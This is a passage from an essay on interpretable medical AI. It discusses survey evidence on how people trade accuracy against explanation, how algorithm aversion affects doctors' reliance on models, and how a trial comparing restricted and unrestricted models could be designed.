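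Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern with larger samples. When 261 Americans rated how important an explanation was for systems between 60 and 90 per cent accurate, the average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every accuracy level. In another study, 1,344 Americans had to trade accuracy against explanation for decisions such as allocating vaccines and hiring staff. They tended to favour accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. People in the other studies had rated explanations as most important under these same conditions.

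Neither study tested a trade-off like RETAIN's. The jurors chose between systems that performed better and worse than humans, and van der Veer and colleagues had set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear. Nussberger and colleagues used a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI with no explanation to a fully explainable one that was "not at all accurate". People who reject a useless system with perfect explanations might well accept one extra error in a hundred in return for an explanation.

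### Whether explanations change what doctors do

People may also want an explanation before they act on a prediction. Nussberger and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who found a joke-recommending AI opaque avoided its recommendations, even when they knew it was more accurate than humans. Hatherley and colleagues cite research finding that this reluctance, called algorithm aversion, is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the system make a mistake, and people who find the system opaque.

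If doctors behave the same way, a restricted model could lead to fewer errors overall even if no one caught any of its mistakes. Suppose a doctor working alone errs in 20 per cent of cases, and she follows the unrestricted model, which errs in 10 per cent, four times out of five. If the cases where she ignores it are typical, her overall error rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 per cent. With the restricted model, which errs in 11 per cent of cases, she reaches the same rate by following it 89 per cent of the time, and a lower rate by following it more often.

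But a doctor who trusts the model more will also follow it more often when it is wrong, so she will catch a smaller share of its errors. Babic and colleagues warn that simple explanations can make people overconfident. One juror in Coventry instead feared that doctors would defer to a machine that is almost always right, especially if it gave no explanation.

These surveys, juries and trust experiments measure what people prefer and whether they rely on a model, but they don't provide values for $c$ and $w$. The same is true of the graduates' choices between heat maps in Mohankumar and colleagues' study.

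A direct test would split similar doctors into three groups and give every group the same cases. One group would use the restricted model and its contributions, one the unrestricted model alone, and one the unrestricted model with a post-hoc explanation. The researchers would count the model errors each group corrected and the correct predictions it overruled. Without the third group, a good result for the restricted model might only show that doctors do better with some explanation than with none.
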